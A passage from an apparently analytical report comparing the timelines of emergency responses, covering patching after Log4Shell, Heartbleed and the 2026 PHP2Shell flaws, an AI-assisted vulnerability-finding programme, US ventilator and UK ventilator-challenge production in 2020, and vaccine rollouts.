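| 3 months | Java libraries that depend on Log4j | 35% | *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* |
| 10 months | The same | 50% | *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* |
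| 10 months | Organisations | 28% | Tenable |

Nearly half of the cloud systems had been patched after ten days, and the share at one month was presumably between Wiz's 45% and Qualys's 70%. Qualys saw patching slow after the first month and suspected that security teams had found it easier to block attacks than to replace the software. Wiz, Qualys and Tenable all sell tools for finding such flaws, so they have a reason to stress how much work remained. Their customers are also probably better prepared than most organisations.

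Libraries took far longer because fixes had to pass through layers of other people's software. Suppose library A uses library B, and B uses Log4j. Java developers almost always specify one exact version of each component, so A usually keeps the old Log4j until B's developers publish an update and A's developers adopt it. Libraries that used Log4j directly recovered fastest. Fifteen months after the disclosure, developers were still publishing new versions that contained the flaw, and 94% of these had picked it up indirectly. *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (2025) found faster updates, with 73% of the packages that incorporated Log4j updating within three months and 95% within a year, possibly because its sample was made up mostly of direct users.

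Tenable's 28% looks worse than the others partly because its test is strict. An organisation that repaired 999 of its 1,000 affected machines would still count as vulnerable, but this is the relevant test for an adversary who needs only one way in. Vumetric's *A year later, Log4Shell still lingers* (2022) reports that the share had risen by 14 percentage points since May, so it had doubled in under five months. Tenable also found that the flaw returned to 29% of the systems whose owners had completely removed it, and identified new equipment as one way it could re-enter a network.

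The Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. The evidence so far fits that forecast. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026) cites a count of about 125,000 potentially vulnerable servers in December 2023. Attackers were still using the flaw in 2025, according to a summary of internet traffic measurements in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

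The fix took days and reaching half of actively managed systems took weeks, so both would fit within even a three-month takeoff. Reaching the remaining systems has already taken far longer than 18 months. If the Board is right, it will also take longer than the 60-month yardstick, which runs from the flaw's disclosure in December 2021 to December 2026.

### The same pattern after Heartbleed

The response to an earlier emergency, Heartbleed, is easier to time. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic for many websites, and it let attackers read private data from a server's memory. Google discovered it on 21 March 2014 and repaired its own servers the same day. It told the OpenSSL developers on 1 April, and they published a fix on 7 April.

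Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues began scanning the internet two days later, as they describe in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014). They sent servers a harmless malformed request that only vulnerable versions would answer. Every eight hours they tested a new random 1% of public internet addresses, and they also tracked the million most popular websites. The scanner missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable machines, so the true numbers were slightly higher than those they reported.

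Scanning began only after the disclosure, so researchers used the server software that sites were running to estimate that between 24% and 55% of the popular sites with encryption had been vulnerable. Two days after the disclosure, 11% still were, so owners had fixed about half of the vulnerable sites on the low estimate and about four-fifths on the high one. All of the 500 most popular sites were safe by then. Progress almost stopped after two weeks, and on 4 June, eight weeks after the fix, 3.1% of the popular sites were still vulnerable.

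Half coverage took about two days for OpenSSL, compared with more than ten for Log4Shell in the cloud. The two populations differ, but OpenSSL was also faster to patch because it was easier to find. Website operators typically ran it directly on internet-facing machines, which anyone could check from outside. Much of Log4j sat deep inside other products, where a scan might miss it.

Installing the fix also did not complete the repair, because attackers might already have copied the secret keys that prove a website's identity. Only 10% of the popular sites that were still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those replacements were useless because they kept the old key.

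Durumeric and colleagues then tested whether warning operators would get more of the remaining machines patched. They left out devices such as printers and security cameras, which made up 56% of the vulnerable machines and which owners probably could not patch at the time. On 28 April they emailed a random half of the contacts responsible for the other machines, and on 7 May they emailed the other half. Just before the second mailing, 39.5% of the first group had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of the second. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed and tried to deal with it. They most often said that vulnerable machines remained because somebody else controlled them or because their own scans had missed them.

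## Mass patching with and against AI: 2026

With Log4Shell, defenders had to repair one flaw in a vast number of places. In 2026, they had thousands of AI-discovered flaws to repair at once, and they had reason to hurry because attackers can use the same kind of model to find flaws. This is the only one of the six historical cases in which defenders used the most advanced AI while racing to stay ahead of attackers.

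### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and ways to exploit them. Many others depend on these organisations' software, and Anthropic wanted them to fix their flaws before attackers had similar tools. It chose not to release the model to the public. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, Anthropic explained that neither it nor any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

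After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 serious ones. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in its Firefox 150 browser, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, or how many customers had installed the fixes.

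In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included operators in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors mostly missing from the first group. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Glasswing's five dates are less tidy than those of the invented substation programme:

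| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Threat recognised | Before 7 April 2026 |
| Decision | 7 April at the latest, when Anthropic launched the programme |
| First useful deployment | By 7 April, when the first fixes were already out |
| Half coverage | Not reached by 2 November for open-source flaws |
| Near-complete coverage | Not reached |

Anthropic had been using the model privately before the programme launched, so the first fixes were already in place by then. It announced on the launch page that open-source maintainers had patched several of the flaws it described, including a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing tool. These dates therefore don't show how long it took to get from decision to first useful deployment, though the time was clearly short for a handful of flaws.

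### Where the queue formed

Progress in open-source software is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find there. Coopersmith (2026) posted the first totals to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined the September figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The latest totals come from Anthropic (2026).

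| Date | Candidate flaws | Checked by outside firms | Reported to maintainers | Fix released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,900 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | – | About 2,550 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 6,376 | 5,087 | 629 |

An outside security firm first reproduces each flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report. The maintainers then write and release a fix, which protects users only once they install it. By 2 November the firms had checked about 17% of the candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 checked reports had gone to maintainers. Some of the other confirmed flaws were duplicates or too minor to fix, and Anthropic says many others were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without the outside check.

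Maintainers had released fixes for 12% of the reports they had received. Fixing half of even the earliest reports took more than five months. Maintainers had 1,596 reports on 22 May, and even if the 629 fixes released by 2 November had each dealt with one of those reports, only 39% would have been fixed. In May Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that figure presumably covers only flaws already patched, like the 17-day average for Log4Shell.

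Between those two dates maintainers released about three fixes a day, while Anthropic sent them about 21 reports a day. At that rate of fixing, they would need nearly four years to clear the reports they already had, well beyond the 18-month yardstick, and longer if new ones kept arriving. The estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release without an announcement and many reports were recent.

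Anthropic had warned in May that the shortage of fixes was partly a real problem, and not only a result of how little time had passed. Several maintainers, many of them volunteers, said they were overloaded, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly. Companies that repair their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used a less capable, publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that a company can change its own code at once, whereas an outsider who finds an open-source flaw has to persuade a busy maintainer to fix it. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since Anthropic did not state how serious the 2,100 flaws were.

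Critics doubt the quality of the findings as well as the speed of the repairs. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. He also counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones in Anthropic's public ledger, though Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes. Five flaws that Mythos reported in curl, a common tool for transferring data, turned out to be one. Anthropic's rate of confirmed findings, 94% in November, includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it overstates how many were worth a maintainer's time.

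The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. Anthropic had already explained, in the update he was criticising, that details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. It follows the industry's convention of allowing up to 90 days before publication. In the meantime it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later check that it has not altered the record. The fingerprints don't help outsiders judge the totals now.

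The table has no figures for installation. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and warns that this doesn't mean users have widely installed it. AI removed the delay in finding flaws, which used to be the slow part, and flaws now wait for people to check them, repair them and install the fixes.

### How long the lead lasted

Glasswing gave defenders an advantage only while attackers lacked a comparable model. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI, its closest rival, seems to have needed less time. By late June, 11 weeks after Glasswing's launch, CyberScoop was naming OpenAI's Daybreak alongside Anthropic's newer Fable 5 as an example of advanced hacking ability. This was a reporter's grouping rather than a test result, but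 in October people credited another OpenAI model with finding PHP2Shell, a pair of serious flaws in the language behind most websites.

Schneier denies that there was any lead, saying Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. But Anthropic reported in May that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. That supports a lead in the spring but doesn't show how many weeks it lasted. If the lead ended in late June, maintainers had fixed between 97 and 421 of the open-source flaws by then.

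A rival's success does not immediately give criminals access to such tools, because OpenAI also restricts who can use its strongest ones. The danger would be greater once an equally capable open-weight model was released, because anyone could download and run it, and its developer could not withdraw it or cut off a user who misused it. Neither the June nor the October date marks such a release, so the lead over attackers may have been longer than the lead over OpenAI.

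On 22 June the heads of the cyber-security agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected advanced AI to exceed what the industry was prepared for and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They asked organisations to patch faster, replace unsupported systems, connect fewer machines to the internet and rehearse their response to a break-in, and acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

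CyberScoop took the warning to mean that such hacking ability would be broadly available to the public within the year, and noted that the agencies cited no secret evidence. The agencies did not specify how many months they meant or what would have happened by then, so later events can't easily prove the forecast right or wrong. As a planning assumption, it still gives maintainers far less time than they would need to work through their existing reports.

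### Three days to patch

The American government had acted before the joint warning. Executive Order 14409, which Tech Jacks Solutions dates to 2 June, gave officials 30 days to produce a new patching rule for civilian agencies. CISA, the government's cyber-security agency, announced the rule eight days later, on 10 June, as Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which updated two earlier directives (CISA, 2026).

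The directive sorts flaws by whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to be using, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it would give them control of the system. If all four are true, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. CISA allowed six days for Log4Shell. According to CyberScoop, agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the deadlines fully. Compliance figures from before that date would cover a transition period.

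The rule is very ambitious by the standards of ordinary organisations. Verizon found that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, about 14 times the three-day limit. Verizon studied companies of all kinds and a wider set of flaws, so the comparison is inexact, but it gives a rough idea of how much agencies would have to change.

Ground News' *CISA Directive Revamps How Agencies Prioritize Vulnerable Systems* reports that Tod Beardsley of the security company runZero questioned whether three days was feasible, and that Emily Long, chief executive of the software company Edera, said the directive dealt with only half of the problem. Tech Jacks Solutions argued that agencies that patch once a quarter would have to rebuild their whole process and have staff who can approve changes in advance. The workload is also growing. The US national database gained more than 17,000 flaws a month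 in October and November 2026, about four times the 2025 average, according to IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026). Patching quickly can also cause failures. IPinfo adds that, according to the US Director of National Intelligence, patching kept some systems from restarting during an outage of the National Security Agency's internal network in November.

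The directive partly addresses the workload objection by letting agencies postpone repairs to low-risk flaws and concentrate on the few that meet all four conditions. Agencies that would have severe difficulty installing a particular patch can ask CISA for help. These provisions make the three-day deadline more realistic for a well-run agency, but they help less when an agency doesn't know what software it has, which was the main cause of delay with Log4Shell.

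Tech Jacks Solutions raised a different objection, about when the clock starts. Attackers can use a flaw before CISA adds it to the list, and until then the flaw does not meet all four conditions. PHP2Shell was a test of that objection a little over four months later.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of around 70% of websites. PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in the language itself that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in, so a website could be open to attack even if its own code was sound.

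Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the discovery. *PHP2Shell* (2026), a guide from the security company Pentest-Tools, credits researchers from Calif, Wiz and OpenAI. Both accounts can be true if the researchers used the model. According to the PHP Foundation's own review, its developers had known of the underlying problem for about two years, but had not seen it as urgent and had gone back and forth over how to fix it without breaking other software. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

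The developers planned to publish the flaws and the fix together on 22 October. Details leaked on 20 October, and they brought the release forward by a day (The Hacker News, *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical PHP2Shell RCE Flaws*, 2026).

| Event | Date, 2026 | Days since the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Threat recognised: developers learn of the underlying problem | About two years earlier | About −730 |
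| First recorded attempt to use the flaws | 17 October | −4 |
| Decision to release early, after the leak | 20 October | −1 |
| First useful deployment: fixes released | 21 October | 0 |
| Near-complete coverage on five managed hosting networks | 23 October | 2 |
| Half coverage of servers on supported versions | By 26 October | 5 |
| CISA adds the flaws to its list | 26 October | 5 |
| Deadline for US agencies | 29 October | 8 |
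| Half coverage of all servers that reveal their version | Not reached by 19 November | Over 29 |

The day between the leak and the release shows only how quickly the developers could publish a nearly finished fix. The two years before the leak are closer to a recognition lag, although the developers may not have understood until 2026 how dangerous the problem was.

Amazon's decoy servers recorded the first attempt four days before the fix was released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the release. Amazon could not explain how the first attacker had learned of the flaws. No patching deadline would have helped against that attacker, because even an owner who installed the fix within the hour would have been four days late.

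The speed of installation depended mainly on who was responsible for it. IPinfo followed 87,865 websites that ran supported versions of PHP and did not yet show the fix on 22 October. On five networks where the hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 96% of these sites showed the fix two days after its release. On cloud servers at Amazon, DigitalOcean, Oracle and Contabo, where each customer installs updates, 13% showed it after two days and 23% after two weeks. The sample leaves out owners who updated on the first day, which makes both groups look somewhat slower than they were but cannot explain such a wide gap. Most of the cloud sites that did not update were running old releases before the flaws became public.

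Censys, which scans the internet, measured a much larger group. It saw about 4.3 million servers a day switch to a fixed version on 22 and 23 October, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). By 26 October the rate had fallen to 346,000 a day.

IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains why progress stalled. On that day, about 24 million of the 43 million servers whose PHP version was visible ran PHP 8.1 or older, for which the developers no longer issue official releases. The developers published code that a skilled owner could build into three of the old versions by hand, but nothing for the rest. Among servers on newer versions, 11 million were already safe and 8.8 million were not, so more than half of the servers with a ready-made fix were safe within five days. Owners of servers on older versions mostly had to move to a newer version of PHP, which can break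 a website written for the old one.

By 30 October, 12.4 million servers had moved to a fixed version and 29.6 million had not, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). Censys relies on the version that each server reports, which overstates the danger because some suppliers repair PHP without changing the version number. But the figures can also understate it, because more than half of PHP servers hide their version, and hiding it removes a server from the count whether or not anyone has fixed it. Many administrators hid theirs after the flaws became public.

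An Austrian survey shows how much this can matter. EY and a partner found 46,182 websites with a vulnerable version a week after the release. When they checked again, 28,622 were still vulnerable and 6,322 had updated, according to Heute's *Tausende Websites in Österreich mit großen PHP-Lücken* (2026). They could no longer assess the remaining 11,000 or so. The number of sites known to be vulnerable therefore fell by 38%, but only 18% of the sites EY could recheck had installed the fix.

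Despite the slow patching, the known harm was modest. The security company Dream reported that intruders had broken into 25 firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, three of them apparently linked to the US government. @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) reported that, by early November, nobody had confirmed a mass break-in. Researchers at Kaspersky, another security company, thought this was because an attack has to suit the exact set-up of each server. In one operation they examined, the attackers had picked only 240 targets from about 19,000 machines. Several countries had also taken government websites offline as a precaution, which protects a site faster than any patch but makes it unavailable. The difficulty of the attack therefore limited the harm more than the speed of the defence did, and better AI could make such attacks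 easier.

Cybernews reports that CISA listed the flaws on 26 October, which gave US agencies three days, until 29 October, to patch them. The deadline fell eight days after the fix and 12 days after the first recorded attempt, so Tech Jacks Solutions was right about the gap. CISA could close part of it by counting the three days from the release of a fix, but it would then have to set emergency deadlines for many flaws that attackers never use.

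On 26 October the PHP developers released another update, for a flaw in a component that PHP uses. Further critical fixes were due on 19 November. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that day that more than half of the 50 million servers originally exposed to PHP2Shell had still not received the first update.

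## Repurposing factories: ventilators in 2020

An emergency rarely leaves time to build a new factory, but governments can ask companies to convert factories they already have. In spring 2020 the American and British governments did this to get ventilators, machines that assist or take over a patient's breathing, because they feared that hospitals would run out as covid-19 spread. The two efforts produced about 95,000 ventilators in under six months, but almost all of them arrived after the first wave had peaked.

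### From the first calls to the last machines

The American health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January, but federal agencies did not begin placing bulk orders for ventilators until mid-March, according to an Associated Press review of contracts in PBS's *U.S. wasted months before preparing for virus pandemic*. Philips, a Dutch manufacturer, was already years late with an earlier order for the national stockpile. According to CBS News, Philips approached the administration on 21 January about speeding up, but the health department took six weeks to respond and then agreed to a further delay.

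General Motors (GM) first spoke to Ventec Life Systems, a ventilator maker in Washington state, on 17 March. They had been working together for ten days when President Trump told his health secretary to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other business. On 8 April the health department announced that it would pay GM $489.4 million for 30,000 ventilators, as CollisionWeek's *U.S. Announces Contract with General Motors for 30,000 Ventilators* (2020) reports. GM built them at an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana.

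Ford worked with GE Healthcare, which licensed a simple air-powered ventilator from Airon, a small Florida company. On 30 March Ford (2020) announced that it would make 50,000 of them within 100 days at a car-parts plant in Michigan. Trump extended the order to GE on 2 April, and a $336 million contract followed in mid-April, according to Medical Product Outsourcing (2020).

In Britain, planners at the National Health Service (NHS) estimated on 12 February that a severe epidemic could require 59,000 hospital beds with ventilators in England, and by 1 March they had raised the estimate to 90,000. According to *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, the NHS had no central register of ventilators and had to ask each hospital trust how many it had. The trusts reported 7,400 at most. On 13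 March the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, started the Ventilator Challenge to get manufacturers to make more. Three days later the prime minister joined a call with industry leaders, and more than 5,000 offers of help came in.

| Event, 2020 | GM and Ventec | Ford and GE Healthcare | UK Ventilator Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat recognised | 31 January | 31 January | 12 February |
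| Decision | 27 March | 2 April | 13 March |
| First useful deployment | By 18 April (22 days after the decision) | Planned for late April | About 13 April (31 days) |
| Half coverage | Planned for about the end of June | Planned for June | By late June |
| Near-complete coverage | 31 August (157 days) | 28 August (148 days) | 3 August (143 days) |

Coverage here means the share of each drive's eventual output that the government had received. This measure is generous because most of the machines went into warehouses.

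General Motors sent its first ventilators to two Chicago-area hospitals about a month after the first phone call (General Motors, 2020). That month is a fairer measure of GM's speed than the 22 days in the table, which are counted from the president's order, because the engineers had already started work by then.

### Output, targets and cost

The British figures below are for machines the Challenge had supplied. Except for the final totals and the June figure from GM's contract, the American figures are schedules that GM published in IndyCar's *GM Shifts to Production of Vital Medical Supplies with Ingenuity, Innovation* (2020) and Ford gave to Just Auto.

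| Cumulative output | UK Ventilator Challenge | GM | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | About 200 | – | – |
| End of April | At most about 800 | Over 600 | 1,500 |
| 1 June | – | 6,132 | 12,000 |
| End of June | 12,300 | Almost 15,000 | 50,000 by 4 July |
| Final total | About 15,150, in August | 30,000, on 31 August | 50,000, on 28 August |

All three drives produced little in April and most of their machines from late May onwards. GM delivered its last ventilator on time, so its schedule is probably a fair guide to its actual output. Ford's contract deadline was 13 July, but according to Bloomberg Law's *Ford Ends Ventilator Production After Making 50,000 for U.S* (2020) it shipped its final unit on 28 August, 46 days late, so its monthly output must have been well below the plan.

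The British government first asked for 30,000 extra ventilators within two weeks. A later submission to ministers said that nobody had meant this to be achievable and that the aim was to "wake up the industry". On 15 April ministers set formal targets for the NHS to have 18,000 mechanical ventilators available by the end of April and 30,000 by the end of June, including those it already had. The NHS had about 11,500 at the end of April and 24,000 at the end of June, and passed 30,000 in early August.

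The Challenge cost £277 million, or about £18,300 per machine. The Cabinet Office spent £113 million of this on designs, parts and factory capacity for machines it never bought. It paid many manufacturers to prepare for production at the same time, before it knew whose machine would work, and promised to cover some of their legal risks. This spending was wasteful by normal standards, but waiting for test results before ordering parts would have added weeks.

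GM's machines cost the American government about $16,300 each and Ford's about $6,700, partly because Ford's were simpler. Ford had announced that its model could be used in intensive care, but the health department later told Univision News that it was not intended for continuous use there. In December, Reuters' *The U.S. has spent billions stockpiling ventilators* (2020) found that almost half of the 140,000 machines the government had added to its stockpile were too basic to treat the severe lung failure that was the main cause of death from covid-19. The number of machines therefore overstates how much protection the American drive provided.

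### Why existing designs beat new ones

The Cabinet Office deliberately backed both new and existing designs, so the Challenge allows a useful comparison of the two. The National Audit Office lists 17 entrants that received support. Eight offered existing machines or adaptations of them, and three of these eight (Penlon, Smiths Medical and Breas Medical) supplied every ventilator the Challenge delivered. The other nine offered designs that the auditors classed as new. Six of these were mechanical ventilators, and none went into mass production for the Challenge.

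The other three new designs were breathing aids for patients who can still breathe for themselves. The government bought one, a device from University College London and the Mercedes Formula 1 team that pushes oxygen through a mask. The health department took it over on 30 March and ordered 10,000. Even for this one, the engineers had adapted an existing device in under 100 hours, according to a CNN report summarised in KFF Health News' *The U.S. Was On Track To Build Cheap, Easy-To-Use Ventilators Years Ago*.

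One reason was approval. The British medical regulator estimated that approving a ventilator normally takes 18 to 24 months, and the German manufacturer Draeger said that a sophisticated model takes five to seven years to get from concept to market. In 2020 the regulator offered a faster emergency route, but new machines still had to pass tests. The regulator also published four versions of its requirements between 18 March and 10 April. The last put more weight on clearing fluid from patients' lungs and helping them start to breathe for themselves, because doctors had learned more about the disease. This left teams that had started with very basic designs further from approval. Penlon, which modified its own anaesthesia machine, got approval in three weeks, according to Meggitt, an aerospace company that helped build it.

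Parts were another constraint. Each Penlon ventilator needed 582 different components, and the Cabinet Office paid for enough parts to make 30,000 machines, about 17.5 million parts. Because the design was nearly settled, the manufacturers could identify scarce components early and place large orders that suppliers prioritised. A team still changing its design can't safely order in such quantities. GM found suppliers for hundreds of parts in little more than a week.

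The Cabinet Office had expected parts to be easier to get for new designs, because manufacturers worldwide would be competing for the components used in existing models. That was a reasonable argument for backing both new and existing designs, but the large manufacturers had enough purchasing power to get the parts they needed.

Established makers also already had the staff and methods to check that a finished machine worked, which new entrants had to develop or borrow. Penlon normally made 40 to 50 machines a month, so it could not have built 11,700 in under three months by itself. Carmakers and aerospace companies built sections of its machine at several sites, another company assembled them, and Penlon did the final testing before shipping. The regulator still had to approve each factory, and production sped up only in early May as more sites were approved.

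However, the Cabinet Office believed that five of the machines it dropped could have met the regulator's requirements with more time. Three of these were new designs, including one from the vacuum-cleaner maker Dyson. Tom Clutton-Brock, who ran the centre that tested the machines, said in Machinery Market that several new models had met the requirements. On 22 April, 40 days after the Challenge began, its expert panel judged that the three suppliers with existing designs could make enough. Demand had fallen by then, and the government soon stopped paying for most of the others. The government chose the existing designs because they were ready first, and it might have used some of the new ones in a longer emergency.

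### Demand peaked before the machines arrived

Covid-19 admissions in England peaked around 14 April. Hospitals there had 6,818 ventilator beds in operation that day, of which 2,849 held covid-19 patients, 1,031 held other patients and 2,938 were empty. About 10,900 ventilators were available across the United Kingdom. The Challenge had made 200 of these, the health department had bought 400 and private hospitals had lent 1,200. The rest already belonged to the NHS.

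Britain got through the peak because fewer people needed ventilators than planners had feared. On 24 March, the day after the lockdown began, the worst case for mid-April was still a need for 17,500 ventilator beds in England alone. In that case, thousands of patients would have had no machine. Meg Hillier, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examines public spending, told the BBC that the country had been "lucky" in this respect (BBC's *Coronavirus*). By 16 September the NHS had received only about 2,150 of the roughly 21,000 machines the government had bought or built. Most of the others were in warehouses.

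The United States also relied on machines it already had. A study cited in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Ventilator Stockpiling and Availability in the US* (2020) estimated that American hospitals had about 62,000 full-featured ventilators and 98,000 simpler ones before the pandemic. The national stockpile held 9,404 more on 1 April, according to The Washington Times (2020). The Daily Dispatch reported that by early that month the government had sent nearly 8,000 stockpiled machines to states, more than half to New York. Stockpiled ventilators need maintenance, however, and The New York Times reported that thousands of them did not work.

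GM had delivered about ten ventilators by mid-April, according to ASME's *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators*. They were useful where they arrived. GM's press release quotes a Chicago patient who recovered on one and was told the hospital had been running out, although a company would naturally publicise such a case. But Michigan Public (2020) reported on 8 April that most of GM's ventilators were due well after the projected peak.

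Later in the summer, the health department had 108,000 ventilators in its stockpile and 12,000 deployed at hospitals, according to Joseph White of Reuters. Doctors had also become more reluctant to use invasive ventilation, which involves putting a tube into the windpipe. The department then cancelled orders for 38,000 machines from two other companies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). It also stopped its Philips contract at 12,300 of the planned 43,000 ventilators (MD+DI's *HHS Ends Ventilator Contract with Philips* (2020)). The government gave 8,722 ventilators to other countries, some of which had few covid-19 cases (Becker's Hospital Review's *US spent $200M to send thousands of ventilators to other countries*).

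### How fast a factory can switch

Conversion was faster than buying ventilators from the usual suppliers, because their order books were full while the car companies had spare space and staff. The British health department began ordering from established companies and overseas factories before the Challenge started, but had received only about 2,600 ventilators by the end of June, compared with the Challenge's 12,300. The American military's supply agency ordered 8,000 from existing suppliers, mostly in late March, and had received 4,200 by August. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Defense Logistics Agency Contracts for Ventilators* (2020) reports that Draeger was quoting a wait of 16 to 18 weeks because it already had orders for 1,500 machines from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and 10,000 from the German government.

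GM and Ford had spare capacity partly because the pandemic had closed car plants, which let them use the buildings and recruit paid volunteers from their workforces. Ford's plant was making car parts again in May, alongside the ventilators. In an emergency that left normal production running, a government would have to decide which goods to give up.

With a proven design, a converted factory can deliver its first machines in about a month, roughly half of a large order in three months and all of it in five. It could finish the order within an 18-month takeoff, but only about half of it within a three-month one. These times depend on the original makers handing over drawings, parts lists and tests. Hospitals also needed trained staff, oxygen and drugs to use the ventilators, and car factories could supply none of these.

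Even a one-month delay can be too long when a threat grows exponentially. When NHS planners made their March estimates, their advice was that demand for ventilator beds was doubling every three days. At that rate, demand would have doubled about ten times, or grown a thousandfold, in the 31 days between the British decision and the first Penlon shipment. Until new ventilators arrive, only existing stock and measures that slow the spread, such as the lockdown, can protect people.

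## Vaccines in three emergencies: 1976, 2009 and 2020

A vaccine can keep people from needing a ventilator, but it is given to healthy people, so regulators want evidence from human trials before they allow general use. In the past fifty years the United States has rushed out a vaccine for its whole population three times, against swine flu in 1976, H1N1 flu in 2009 and covid-19 in 2020.

| Event | Swine flu | H1N1 flu | Covid-19 |
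|---|---|---|---|
| Threat recognised | Mid-February 1976 | 15 April 2009 | 11 January 2020 |
| Decision | 24 March 1976 | 22 May 2009 | 15 May 2020 |
| First useful deployment: first public doses | 1 October 1976 (191 days) | 5 October 2009 (136 days) | 14 December 2020 (213 days) |
| Half coverage | Never: about a fifth of the population | Never: about a quarter of the population | 18 April 2021 (338 days) |

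The days in brackets run from the decision. For covid-19, half coverage means that half of American adults had received at least one dose.

### From a genetic sequence to half of American adults

Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Within two days, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of a vaccine, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. It was an mRNA vaccine, which can be made without growing the virus. It gives human cells temporary instructions for making a protein from the virus's surface, so that the immune system learns to recognise it.

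On 15 May 2020 the American government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Public vaccination began on 14 December. Half of American adults had received at least one dose by 18 April 2021, and half were fully vaccinated by 25 May.

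The length of the effort depends on the starting date:

| Counting from | To the first public dose | To one dose for half of adults | To full vaccination for half of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence shared, 11 January 2020 | 338 days | 463 days | 500 days |
| First volunteer's dose, 16 March | 273 days | 398 days | 435 days |
| Warp Speed announced, 15 May | 213 days | 338 days | 375 days |

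The announcement is the formal decision date, but counting from it makes the effort look faster than it was, because Moderna had already been testing its vaccine on people for two months. The sequence is a better starting point for planning against an unknown germ, because this type of vaccine can't be designed without it and defenders could not have started much earlier.

Moderna's vaccine gives the clearest breakdown:

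| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January 2020 | 2 |
| Making and checking the first trial doses | 13 January – 16 March | 63 |
| Phase 1, until phase 2 began | 16 March – 29 May | 74 |
| Phase 2, until phase 3 began | 29 May – 27 July | 59 |
| Phase 3 and the FDA's review | 27 July – 18 December | 144 |
| Distribution of all authorised vaccines, to half of adults | 18 December – 18 April 2021 | 121 |

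Phase 1 trials check safety, usually in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for common side effects and signs of effectiveness in up to a few hundred people, and phase 3 trials test the vaccine in thousands. Testing on people and reviewing the results took about four-fifths of the time between sequence and authorisation, and design took less than 1%. Production has no separate row because it ran alongside the trials.

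### How the companies saved time

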